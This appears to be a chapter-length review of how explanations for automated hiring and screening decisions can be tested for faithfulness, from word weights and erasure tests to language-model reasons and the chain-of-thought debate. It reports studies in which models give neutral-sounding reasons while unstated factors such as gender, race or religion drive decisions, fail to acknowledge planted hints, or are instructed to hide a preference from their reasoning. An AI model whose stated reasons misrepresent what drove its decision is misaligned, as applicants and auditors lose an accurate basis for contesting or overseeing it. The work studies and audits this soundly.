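The team filled in a handful of missing transcripts by hand, but one speaker used sign language and has no transcript. If the system counted this as zero words, it lowered the speaker's score for not talking. That reason would be indefensible even if the report correctly traced the score to it.

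Wicaksana's master's thesis, *Layered Regression Analysis on Multimodal Approach for Personality and Job Candidacy Prediction* (2017), improved the system's accuracy by adding measurements of emotion and voice. It replaced the plain average with a second regression, so in the fourth step an engineer would have to multiply by a learned weight instead of dividing by four.

### Weights for single words

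Malik and colleagues looked at the words themselves. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence for or against selecting someone, to find the most informative word stems. "Selected" here means an interview score of at least 0.6 and "rejected" a score of at most 0.4. The weight of a stem is:

weight = Pr(selected | stem) / Pr(rejected | stem)

If 67 speakers who use a stem are selected for every 10 who are rejected, its weight is 6.7. The likelihood ratio, Pr(stem | selected) / Pr(stem | rejected), compares how common the stem is among selected and rejected speakers. Multiplying it by the overall odds of selection gives the weight. The training clips contain 2,134 selected and 1,875 rejected speakers, so those odds are 1.14 and the weight and likelihood ratio are nearly the same.

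| Score | Stems and their weights |
|---|---|
| Interview | lucki 6.7, dead −6.5, achiev 6.1, discuss 6.1 |
| Conscientiousness | a swear word −13.0, healthy 10.6, diet 8.2, dead −6.2 |
| Openness | perfectli −6.6, limit 6.6, young 6.6, knowledg −5.8 |
| Emotional stability | lucki 6.7, dead −6.5, discuss 6.1, maintain −5.8 |

A ratio can't be negative, so the minus signs must mark stems that count against the speaker.

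Malik and colleagues write that a weight of 10 makes people who use a stem ten times as likely to be selected as people who don't, but this does not follow from their formula. A weight of 6.7 for "lucki" means that about 87% of its users were selected, compared with 53% of all speakers in the training clips, so its users were about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as speakers overall.

The weights may also partly reflect chance. If eight speakers use a stem that has no effect on selection, there is still about a 5% chance that at least seven of them are selected, which would give the stem a weight of 7 or more. Among 1,000 such stems, about 50 would look this informative. Malik and colleagues started with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, many of which probably occur in only a few clips, and reported the most extreme results. They point out that some weights are intuitive, such as those for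 "achieve" and swearing. But "knowledge" counts against openness, which is harder to explain.

Even a reliable weight may be a poor reason for one person's score. In the naive Bayes classifier, a single word can decide the outcome. If Mira's other words give her odds of 3 to 1 in favour of selection, saying "dead" divides those odds by about 6.5, and she is rejected. "You said 'dead'" would be a faithful reason, but it would be the same reason whether she had said that her father was dead or that a recipe was dead simple.

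For any other model, the weight shows only that speakers who used the word tended to get low scores. People who say "healthy" and "diet" may run polished fitness channels with good lighting, and a model could be responding to the lighting. The classifier was also weak, sorting 63.2% of test clips correctly when always choosing the more common answer would get about 55%.

### Selecting the words before scoring them

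A system can avoid the gap between quotation and score by giving the scoring model only the quotation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a system from two neural networks. The generator receives the whole text and selects a few words, called the rationale. The encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. This design resembles a trait bottleneck, with a short quotation in place of the five trait scores.

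Nobody tells the generator which words to select. The two networks learn together by minimising:

cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The encoder must still predict accurately, so the selected words have to be sufficient for the prediction.

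Lei and colleagues tested this on beer reviews with separate ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. For appearance, the best version selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. A model that used attention weights to pick the words reached 81%, and a simpler model based on word pairs reached 38%. The best version's selections were therefore on the right topic, which makes them plausible. Their faithfulness depends on the design, in which the encoder received only the selected words.

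However, joint training can cause leakage, as in a trait bottleneck. The generator could learn to select "the" for candidates who should get low scores and "and" for the rest. The recruiter would then receive "the" as the reason for a low score.

The remedy is again to train the two parts separately. In *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) treat models of this kind as inherently faithful only if the two parts are independent. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) presents one such method, FRESH. According to DeYoung and colleagues, it derives importance scores for the words, uses the scores to train one model to extract a rationale, and trains an independent model to predict from the extracted words. The second model might still pick up accidental patterns in the selection, as with sequential training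 of a trait bottleneck.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* that earlier methods mostly trained the selected words to predict the right label and neglected how those words relate to the full text. Their method therefore also trains the selection to produce internal features and outputs similar to those from the whole text, and they report much better results.

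Training can also fail. Lei and colleagues' method has to try random selections because there are too many to compare them all. When DeYoung and colleagues trained it without human-marked words, the selection failed on two of the seven datasets and had no overlap with the words people had marked. Accurate predictions don't guarantee a useful quotation, since on one of those two datasets the predictions were almost as good as with a working selection (an F1 score of 0.648 compared with 0.655).

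A company also can't add this design to a scoring model it already has. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) makes this objection and adds that the method requires rather simple architectures that don't give the best results. The second claim is too strong, because DeYoung and colleagues built versions with BERT, a large pretrained language network. On film reviews, Lei and colleagues' method scored about 0.92 with BERT, compared with 0.97 for a model that used the whole text. On a fact-checking task, a version that selected whole sentences scored 0.877, compared with 0.870. But that version learned from sentences people had marked, and a hiring company would have to pay people to mark them.

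### Deleting the quoted words

For a model that receives the whole answer, the natural check is an erasure test, which removes the quoted words and measures how far the output moves. DeYoung and colleagues use two versions. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its decision given the whole text x, and let r be the quotation:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

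Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the quotation should make the model less confident. If it is negative, the model became more confident without the supposed reason. Sufficiency should be low, because the quotation alone should lead to nearly the same decision. Despite the name, a low number means that the quotation is sufficient.

Suppose Mira applies for a shop job and types this answer about her last one: "I missed the stocktake in December. I usually look after my son on Saturdays, but I took over two shifts when colleagues were ill." The model rejects her with a probability of 0.72, and the system quotes "I missed the stocktake" as the reason. An engineer tests that phrase and another one:

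| Phrase | Rejection probability without it | With it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed the stocktake" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| "I usually look after my son on Saturdays" | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The quotation is accurate, and a recruiter would find it a sensible reason. But the model would have rejected Mira even if she had not said those words, and would have invited her if she had not mentioned her son.

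The engineer may have to try deleting phrases in combination, as with changes to trait scores. If Mira had also written that her childminder was away at weekends, deleting either phrase alone might change little. A fair comparison also uses quotations of equal length, because a system that quoted the entire answer would get a perfect sufficiency score of 0 without explaining anything.

DeYoung and colleagues compared three methods of ranking words by importance with a baseline of random selection. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each word's numerical representation. LIME repeatedly deletes words and fits a simple surrogate model to the resulting changes in the output. Attention uses the weights the network learned to give to different parts of the text. The table shows their results for film reviews, averaged over selections of different lengths.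 A higher number in the last column means closer agreement with the words people marked.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both erasure tests, and attention agreed best with people. LIME may have had an advantage because it picks words by deleting words, which is also how the tests work. Even so, the table shows that the explanation people find most natural is not necessarily the one that best identifies what affected the output.

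This result bears on a long dispute about attention weights. They are convenient reasons because the network computes them anyway, and a developer can colour in the words with the highest weights. Critics object that a word can have a high weight without itself influencing the output. DeYoung and colleagues cite eight papers for the view that attention weights are not faithful in general. They suggest the reason is that the network has already mixed each word's representation with those of its neighbours, so a weight on "Saturdays" may reflect "son". They also cite work showing that developers can easily train a model to have deceptive attention weights. Some evidence does favour attention weights. Deleting the words with the highest weights from film reviews lowered the model's confidence about twice as much as deleting random words, though on the fact-checking task the two drops were almost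 equal (0.037 and 0.034). Developers can use attention weights to choose which words to test, but they still need to check whether deleting those words changes the output.

### Whether a broken sentence is a fair test

Deleting Mira's phrase about her son leaves "I missed the stocktake in December. , but I took over two shifts when colleagues were ill." The model was probably never trained on a sentence like this. The rejection probability might fall because the mention of childcare is gone or because the grammar is broken. A quotation on its own is even less like a normal answer.

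One reply is to retrain the model on texts with words missing, so that gaps become normal. DeYoung and colleagues attribute this approach to Hooker and colleagues (2019). *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that the test results then don't apply to the model in use, because retraining produces a different one. Mira wants to know why the original model rejected her. A company could avoid this objection by training its model on texts with gaps before the model scores any candidates.

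Another reply is to erase words partly instead of deleting them whole. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes soft erasure, which sets some of the numbers that represent each word to zero. In the removal test, a word with an importance of 0.9 keeps each of its numbers with a probability of 0.1, and a word with an importance of 0.2 keeps each with a probability of 0.8. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that soft versions of the two tests have proved more robust than the hard ones. Partly erased words are still unnatural input, but they change the text less than deletion does.

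Jacovi and Goldberg mention another check, deleting the words the explanation treats as *least* relevant, which should leave the decision unchanged. If deleting an irrelevant phrase of similar length moves Mira's probability just as much, broken grammar is the likely cause.

For a single candidate, the clearest test is to replace the phrase with another natural one. The engineer could write "I usually play football on Saturdays" and score the answer again. If the rejection probability falls to about 0.41 too, bad grammar can't be the reason. The result depends on the replacement, because mentioning football might itself lower the probability, so the engineer should try several.

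When a video model uses both the transcript and the audio, deleting a phrase from the transcript still leaves it in the audio, and the model may still respond to the voice. An engineer would have to change both inputs to test the phrase as a whole.

### Scoring written interviews

Words matter more when a system has no other input. Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (2022), in *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions*, describe InterviewBERT, a version of BERT that their company, Sapia, trained further on more than 3 million interview answers. Candidates typed answers to five to seven questions in an online chat, averaging 110 words per answer. Each candidate's answers together contain well over ten times as many words as a ChaLearn clip.

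The system predicts how candidates rate themselves on a personality questionnaire, so it does not predict apparent personality. The questionnaire covers six traits, including honesty-humility, which the Big Five lacks. The predictions correlated with the self-ratings at 0.37 on average, ranging from 0.28 for agreeableness to 0.45 for openness. The text therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in an average trait (0.37 squared) and 8% in agreeableness.

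Dai and colleagues offer heatmaps as explanations, with darker shading for words that receive more attention. They consider these "reasonable language-level explanations", but they don't report deleting the dark words to see whether the scores changed. The heatmaps also describe only the first of two steps, in which InterviewBERT turns each answer into 768 numbers. A separate random forest then computes the trait score from those numbers. If the forest ignored the numbers that a dark word had influenced, the word would stay dark even though the score didn't depend on it.

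A highlighted phrase also can't show the effect of something spread over the whole answer, such as its length. Candidates' own ratings of their emotionality had almost no correlation with the length of their answers (0.02), but InterviewBERT's predictions of emotionality had a weak one (0.13). This doesn't prove that length affected the score.

Developers can now build a text-only system by asking a general-purpose language model for a score and a supporting quotation in the same request. Simple software can confirm that the quotation appears in the answer. To test whether the quotation influenced the score, someone still has to change the answer and request a new score, preferably several times, since the output can vary between identical requests. An outside auditor can also do this, because it requires no access to the model's internals.

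### Quoting words that nobody said

Typed answers have the advantage that the candidate chose every word, whereas spoken answers must first be transcribed. The ChaLearn organisers paid human transcribers, but a company with thousands of recordings is more likely to use speech-recognition software.

Suppose a candidate says "I led the night shift" and the transcription software writes "I left the night shift". The scoring model lowers her score because of that sentence, and the system quotes it as the reason. The quotation would pass both erasure tests, because the words were in the model's input and lowered the score. It would correctly explain the model's decision but misreport what the candidate said. Someone would have to compare the transcript with the recording to find the error.

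If the transcription software gets 5% of words wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 30% of seven-word quotations contain at least one error. At a 15% error rate, about 68% do. If the software makes more mistakes with one accent than another, candidates with that accent will more often lose points for things they never said. Their accent would affect their scores even though the scoring model receives no sound, and deleting words from the transcript would not reveal this effect. A company could reduce this risk by letting candidates correct their transcripts before the system scores them.

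## Reasons written by a language model

The system that rejected Mira computed her score first and then had a language model write a reason for it. A company can also have one model write the reason and make the decision. The model receives a résumé or transcript and a job description, writes two or three sentences about the candidate, and ends with "interview" or "reject". A multimodal model, which also accepts images or sound, can do this with a video. It might write that Mira "rarely smiles and speaks in a flat voice, which suggests low agreeableness" before rejecting her.

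Writing the reason first keeps the model from fitting it to a decision already written, but the model might have rejected her whatever reason it wrote.

### How a reason written first can fail to matter

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. When the model reaches the decision, that text includes both the résumé and the reason it has just written. The résumé can therefore affect the decision directly or through the reason, much as the clip could affect the mixed system's score directly or through the traits.

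Mira's typed answer about her last shop job mentions a missed stocktake and looking after her son on Saturdays. A model might write "She missed an important stocktake" and then reject her with a probability of 0.90. An engineer can replace that sentence with "She covered shifts for ill colleagues" and let the model finish. If the probability of rejection falls to 0.40, the written reason had a large effect on the decision. If it falls only to 0.87, the reason had little effect, and the model may be responding to the mention of her son. As with deleted phrases, the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and that could also change the probability.

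A reason can pass this test and still conceal what led to the decision. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R)

Here Q is the question, R is the written reasoning and A is the answer. The first factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, and the second is the probability that it then gives this answer. The researchers estimated which answer a model favoured beforehand by recording how probable each answer was when the model answered without reasoning. Their main results concern Mistral-7B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When the model strongly favoured one answer from the start, its reasoning was shorter, explained that answer more and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to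 end up supporting that answer.

The same could happen to Mira. If the mention of childcare makes a rejection likely, it may also make the model more likely to write a sentence about the stocktake, which may then make the rejection almost certain. The engineer's test would correctly show that the sentence mattered, but the model would have written it because of her son. Wan and colleagues found correlations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes this pattern plausible but doesn't show how common it is in hiring.

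Asking a model to explain a decision can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which asking models for explanations made them less accurate. It also warns against judging faithfulness from a single output.

### Factors that the reasons leave out

An unverbalised factor is a feature of the input that changes a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turn this idea into a test. They call such a factor an "unverbalized bias", and use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For one factor, the test works like this:

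1. Write two versions of each résumé that differ only in the factor, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila".
2. Have the model write its reasoning and a decision for both versions.
3. Count the pairs in which the model invites only the first version (n₁) and those in which it invites only the second (n₂).
4. Use McNemar's test to check whether n₁ and n₂ differ by more than chance would explain.
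5. Check how often the model cites the factor as a justification in those pairs. If it does so in at most 30% of them, the factor is unverbalised.

McNemar's test ignores the pairs with matching decisions. In its simplest form, it computes (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂), which is large when most of the changes go the same way. Suppose a model decides on 1,336 pairs and invites only Neila in 60 (n₁) and only Neil in 20 (n₂). The women's interview rate is 3.0 percentage points higher, the statistic is 20, and chance would produce a result this lopsided about 8 times in a million. If the counts were 340 and 300, the difference would still be 3.0 points, but the statistic would be 2.5, which chance could easily produce. In the first case, gender would be an unverbalised factor if the model cited it in no more than 24 of the 80 pairs.

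The test shows that gender changed some decisions, but not which ones. In the 20 pairs where only Neil got an interview, the model may have been responding to his gender, or its answers may vary from one request to the next. The same variation could account for some of the 60 pairs that favoured Neila. A man whom the model rejects can therefore learn only that his gender may have counted against him.

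Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors. A language model proposed them after reading 30 inputs per task, and another generated the paired versions. A third model judged whether the edits changed anything besides the intended factor, and this check removed 42% of the proposals. Because testing many factors produces some false alarms, the researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors tested.

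They applied the procedure to seven models and 1,336 hiring inputs, each a résumé with a job description. The table shows the unverbalised effects they found, in percentage points. A range means that several ways of varying the factor gave different values.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for names or affiliations suggesting a Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
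| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages.

A factor marked with a dash may still have had an effect, because the procedure discards factors that a model often cites. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The definition also counts dismissing a factor as citing it. If a model writes that an applicant's background is irrelevant but the background changes the decision anyway, the factor does not count as unverbalised, even though the reader gets a false denial, which is worse than silence.

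In one example from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that had the same financial details but differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

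Each of the two loan explanations is reasonable when read alone, because a high debt ratio can justify a rejection and good credit can outweigh a high ratio. A reader has to compare the two explanations to see that the ratio does not explain why the decisions differ.

These effects are small, and for about a third of all the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected in hiring, lending and university admissions, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The direction is more convincing, since all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. But several of these effects come from different wordings of the same factor, so they are not 43 independent findings.

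The researchers also tested the procedure on known hidden preferences by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour a factor and keep it out of its reasoning. The procedure caught 85% of these cases. The model that checked whether the reasoning cited a factor agreed with human labels on 84 of 100 samples. When they disagreed, it was more often because the model found a citation and people didn't, which would make the procedure miss some unverbalised factors. The procedure also can't find factors that no person or model has suggested testing.

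### Changing what the model represents

The résumés came from an earlier study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), in which the researchers picked race and gender by hand and varied the instructions. Models showed little bias when a simple prompt told them not to discriminate. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The prompts still told the models not to discriminate, and the models still gave neutral-sounding grounds in their written reasoning.

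In another experiment, anonymous résumés listed membership of an alumni technology network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. This line alone could still bias the decisions, but it does not isolate race because the universities also differ in prestige.

To get closer to the cause, Karvonen and Marks changed numbers inside the open models, much as an engineer changed Mira's trait score. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers proceeded as follows:

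1. They ran a model on texts about, for example, women and men, and averaged its activations for each group.
2. They took the difference between the averages, after some rescaling, as the direction u that separates the groups.
3. They computed how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model assessed a résumé, they moved its activations v to that midpoint: v′ = v + (b − v·u)u.

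If women's texts averaged 3 along this direction and men's averaged 1, the edit would set every résumé to 2. The model could no longer use this direction to tell them apart, while the rest of its activations stayed the same. The edit typically reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5 points. It also reduced the bias in the university experiment, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts. This is good evidence that information about race and gender inside the models influenced their decisions, and that their written reasons did not reveal this influence.

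A direction found in this way may represent more than gender, since texts about women and men can also differ in other ways. The edit makes decisions fairer, but it does not make the stated reasons more complete. If a model also favours graduates of one university for their prestige, it may still do so after the edit, without this appearing in its reasons.

### Requiring a rationale

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether requiring reasons makes models concentrate on qualifications, even if those reasons leave out factors like these. The study, which tested 18 models in Singapore, started with 100 anonymous résumés, each generated for a real job description. The researchers then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, without changing the qualifications.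 Including the originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

In one task, a model compared an altered résumé with its original and chose the better candidate. In another, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Each task had two prompts, one that asked only for the verdict or score and one that first asked for a rationale of two to three sentences. The table gives averages across the models, and 0 is ideal on every measure.

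| Task | Measure | Verdict only | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Gap between the best- and worst-treated groups | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Comparing | Distance from an even split of wins | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Scoring | Gap between the best- and worst-treated groups | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| Scoring | Distance from all versions sharing the top score | 0.702 | 0.759 |

In the first row, the best-treated group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's, and 7.2 points higher when the model wrote a rationale. All four averages rose with rationales, but some models improved while others got worse, and none of the four tests of whether models mostly moved in one direction was significant. Tan and colleagues conclude that rationales are not a reliable remedy. They also suggest that rationales may amplify bias, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

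The candidates' qualifications were identical, so the gaps should have narrowed if writing about qualifications first had made the decision depend on them. But comparing outcomes does not test whether the rationales were faithful. A model that wrote "Robotics Club suggests an interest in technology" and favoured the candidate for that reason would have widened the gap even though its rationale was faithful.

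The models in Singapore also tended to favour men with Chinese or Caucasian markers, while the models in the American-style tests favoured women and Black candidates, so a company can't correct for unverbalised factors by assuming they always favour the same group.

### Omitted factors and invented reasons

In the examples so far, the models left out something that affected their decisions. A model can also invent a reason by citing something that is false or had no effect on its decision. Both faults can occur in one explanation. In the loan example, the model left out the religious affiliation, and the debt ratio may be a real but incomplete reason.

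Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure both faults together. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with good problem-solving skills. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. It cited traits or skills in 85% of its explanations, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Some of its explanations cited her greater age and experience, and again none cited gender.

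Their method compares two numbers for every concept in a question. The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the answer probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across concepts, so a score of 1 means the model cites concepts in proportion to their effect.

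Mira's typed answer provides an example. The model originally rejects her with a probability of 0.72.

| What changes | New rejection probability | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed stocktake | 0.70 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Looking after her son | 0.41 | 0.209 | 0% |
| Covering shifts | 0.80 | 0.017 | 30% |

The correlation of −0.80 shows that the explanations are badly wrong, and the individual rows show how. The stocktake is an invented reason: the model often cites it, but it has almost no effect. Childcare is an omitted factor. As with the add-on system, refuting the stated reason would not get Mira an interview.

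Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations left out its influence on their answers. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answers. All three models are now old, but the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor could apply it to a current one.

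### Supplying the fact that was missing

Models often cite missing information as a reason for rejecting a candidate, as in "her résumé shows no management experience". One way to test such a reason is to add the missing fact and ask the model again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, runs this test on small open models. Its "candidates" are entities in a question-answering data set, such as films and people, each with a short profile, rather than job applicants.

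In one item, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the film whose director died later. The reason it gave for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving 2010 as the year of the director's death, and the model switched to this film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the choice, nor did adding either sentence to the profile of a film that the model had not mentioned. On this item, the stated reason seems to have been a real reason for the model's choice.

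The test covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and 387 items in total. Supplying the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). This ratio is the number of items in which only the missing fact changed the choice, divided by the number in which only the irrelevant sentence did. Counts of 25 and 7 fit the ratio, its interval and the published significance level. If those are the counts, the missing fact made a net difference in 18 of the 387 items, or less than 5%. Readers who see only the odds ratio could easily think the stated reasons mattered more than that.

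The effect did not appear in a second set of three models, although with 314 items the test may have been too small to detect it. It was also not significant when the original models chose among six candidates instead of four.

The strongest result came from a sentence unrelated to the stated reason. In the version with six candidates, this sentence attracted the model's choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The location of the new text therefore mattered even when its content was irrelevant. Without this control, a tester could easily credit the missing fact with a change that any added sentence would have caused. A company that adds "managed a team of five" to a rejected résumé should also try adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the candidate's favourite walk.

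The experiment also found false reasons. In about 32% of the specific rejections in an early trial, the model wrote that a profile lacked something it contained. The models named something missing from a rejected profile in 72.5% of items when asked for reasons, compared with 20.8% when not asked, while their accuracy hardly changed. False complaints are the easiest fault to detect, because a recruiter can catch them by reading the résumé. Someone has to edit the input to catch a true statement that had no effect, and has to suspect the right factor before they can catch an omission.

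### Reasons drawn from an image

A multimodal model's comments on Mira's smile raise the same problems. A study of simpler visual questions suggests that omissions may be more common with images. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. They added cues that pointed to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. Some cues were in the text, such as "According to me, the answer is (B)", and others in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning cited the cue as relevant.

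Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, cited the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even these models cited visual cues less often than textual ones. If the pattern carries over to interviews, the lighting in Mira's bedroom might influence a model's decision while the model gives her smile as the reason. An engineer could test this by brightening the video and asking the model again.

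Some of the reasoning contradicted itself by arguing for one object and then choosing the other. A recruiter could notice such a contradiction without an experiment, but it is easier to recognise when the question has a correct answer, as distance from the camera does. If a model describes Mira as warm but reserved and then gives her a low agreeableness score, it may be inconsistent or may just have given more weight to her reserve.

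### The dispute over written reasoning

Researchers call reasoning that a model writes out before its answer a chain of thought. They disagree about whether it can serve as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that on its own it can't. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought and found that about 22% relied on the text as an account of how the model works. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

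1. A chain of thought explains a decision only if it is faithful.
2. To be faithful, its steps must affect the decision, the decision must depend on them, and they must include every important cause.
3. Experiments keep finding chains of thought that fail these conditions.
4. A reader often can't tell from the text whether it fails.
5. So a chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision unless someone has also tested it.

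They add the condition that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that it is not strictly necessary because a model can reason badly.

For the third premise, Barez and colleagues cite tests in which researchers slipped the answer into a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a remembered table of sums with direct addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

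Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to relying on this kind of evidence. Newer models are less easily misled by planted hints, so the tests become uninformative, and they never measured how much a typical explanation gets right. The alternative they propose starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave a model a case, such as an employee who might leave the company, and recorded its answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

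NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.08 / 0.30, or 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. In 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning all five predictions were wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene actively. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

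These results challenge the third premise if it means that chains of thought are usually worthless. They challenge the conclusion less, because an explanation can help with prediction without reporting a cause, as the add-on system's sentence about Mira might.

Mayne and colleagues anticipated this objection and replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. NSG fell from between 30% and 36% to between 28% and 33%. They take the difference as evidence that a model has some privileged knowledge of itself. That may well be true, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, outsiders guessed how job candidates' files influence readers about as well as the readers themselves could report it.

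Explanations can also support useful predictions while omitting a factor that affects the model's decisions. In the example with Neil and Neila, 94% of the pairs got matching decisions, so an observer who knew nothing about the effect of gender would still predict the second decision correctly 94% of the time. The omission would barely affect an average measure like NSG. Mayne and colleagues found that changes in sex or race did not make explanations of income predictions more misleading than usual, as one would expect if such factors rarely decide a case.

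The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Noah Siegel, the last author of the positive case, and Iván Arcuschin also co-wrote the critical paper, which recommends that people continue to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a reader must be able to learn from an explanation. An auditor who wants a rough idea of how a model treats applicants can reasonably use its explanations. But Mira needs to know what lowered her own chances, and for her the critics' conclusion holds.

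The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025, and most of the models in the hiring studies are older, so the rates may differ in the models companies use now. Any difference is unlikely to depend on size alone, since larger proprietary models did not consistently get higher NSG scores than smaller ones.

### Whether screening needs written reasoning

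Another defence of chains of thought is that if a model can't solve a hard problem without writing down intermediate steps, its answer must depend partly on what it wrote. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may play a larger causal role in such tasks, but they note that models sometimes do better after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from what the text says. Even when the content matters, the argument shows only that the decision depends partly on the text, which could still omit other factors that influenced the decision.

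For most screening, the argument fails before that point, because the models don't need to write anything. Karvonen and Marks obtained decisions from models that gave no reasons, as did Tan and colleagues. Judging whether someone seems agreeable or would fit into a team also resembles the everyday questions on which written reasoning helps less reliably. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on algebra problems by 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. On common-sense questions, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 14.

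Some parts of screening require intermediate steps. Suppose a job requires five years of experience and Mira has held six overlapping part-time posts. A model that writes out the dates, subtracts the overlaps and gets four years and two months has probably used that calculation, and a recruiter can check it. If the model writes that she "would not thrive in a fast-paced team", its decision did not require an intermediate result.

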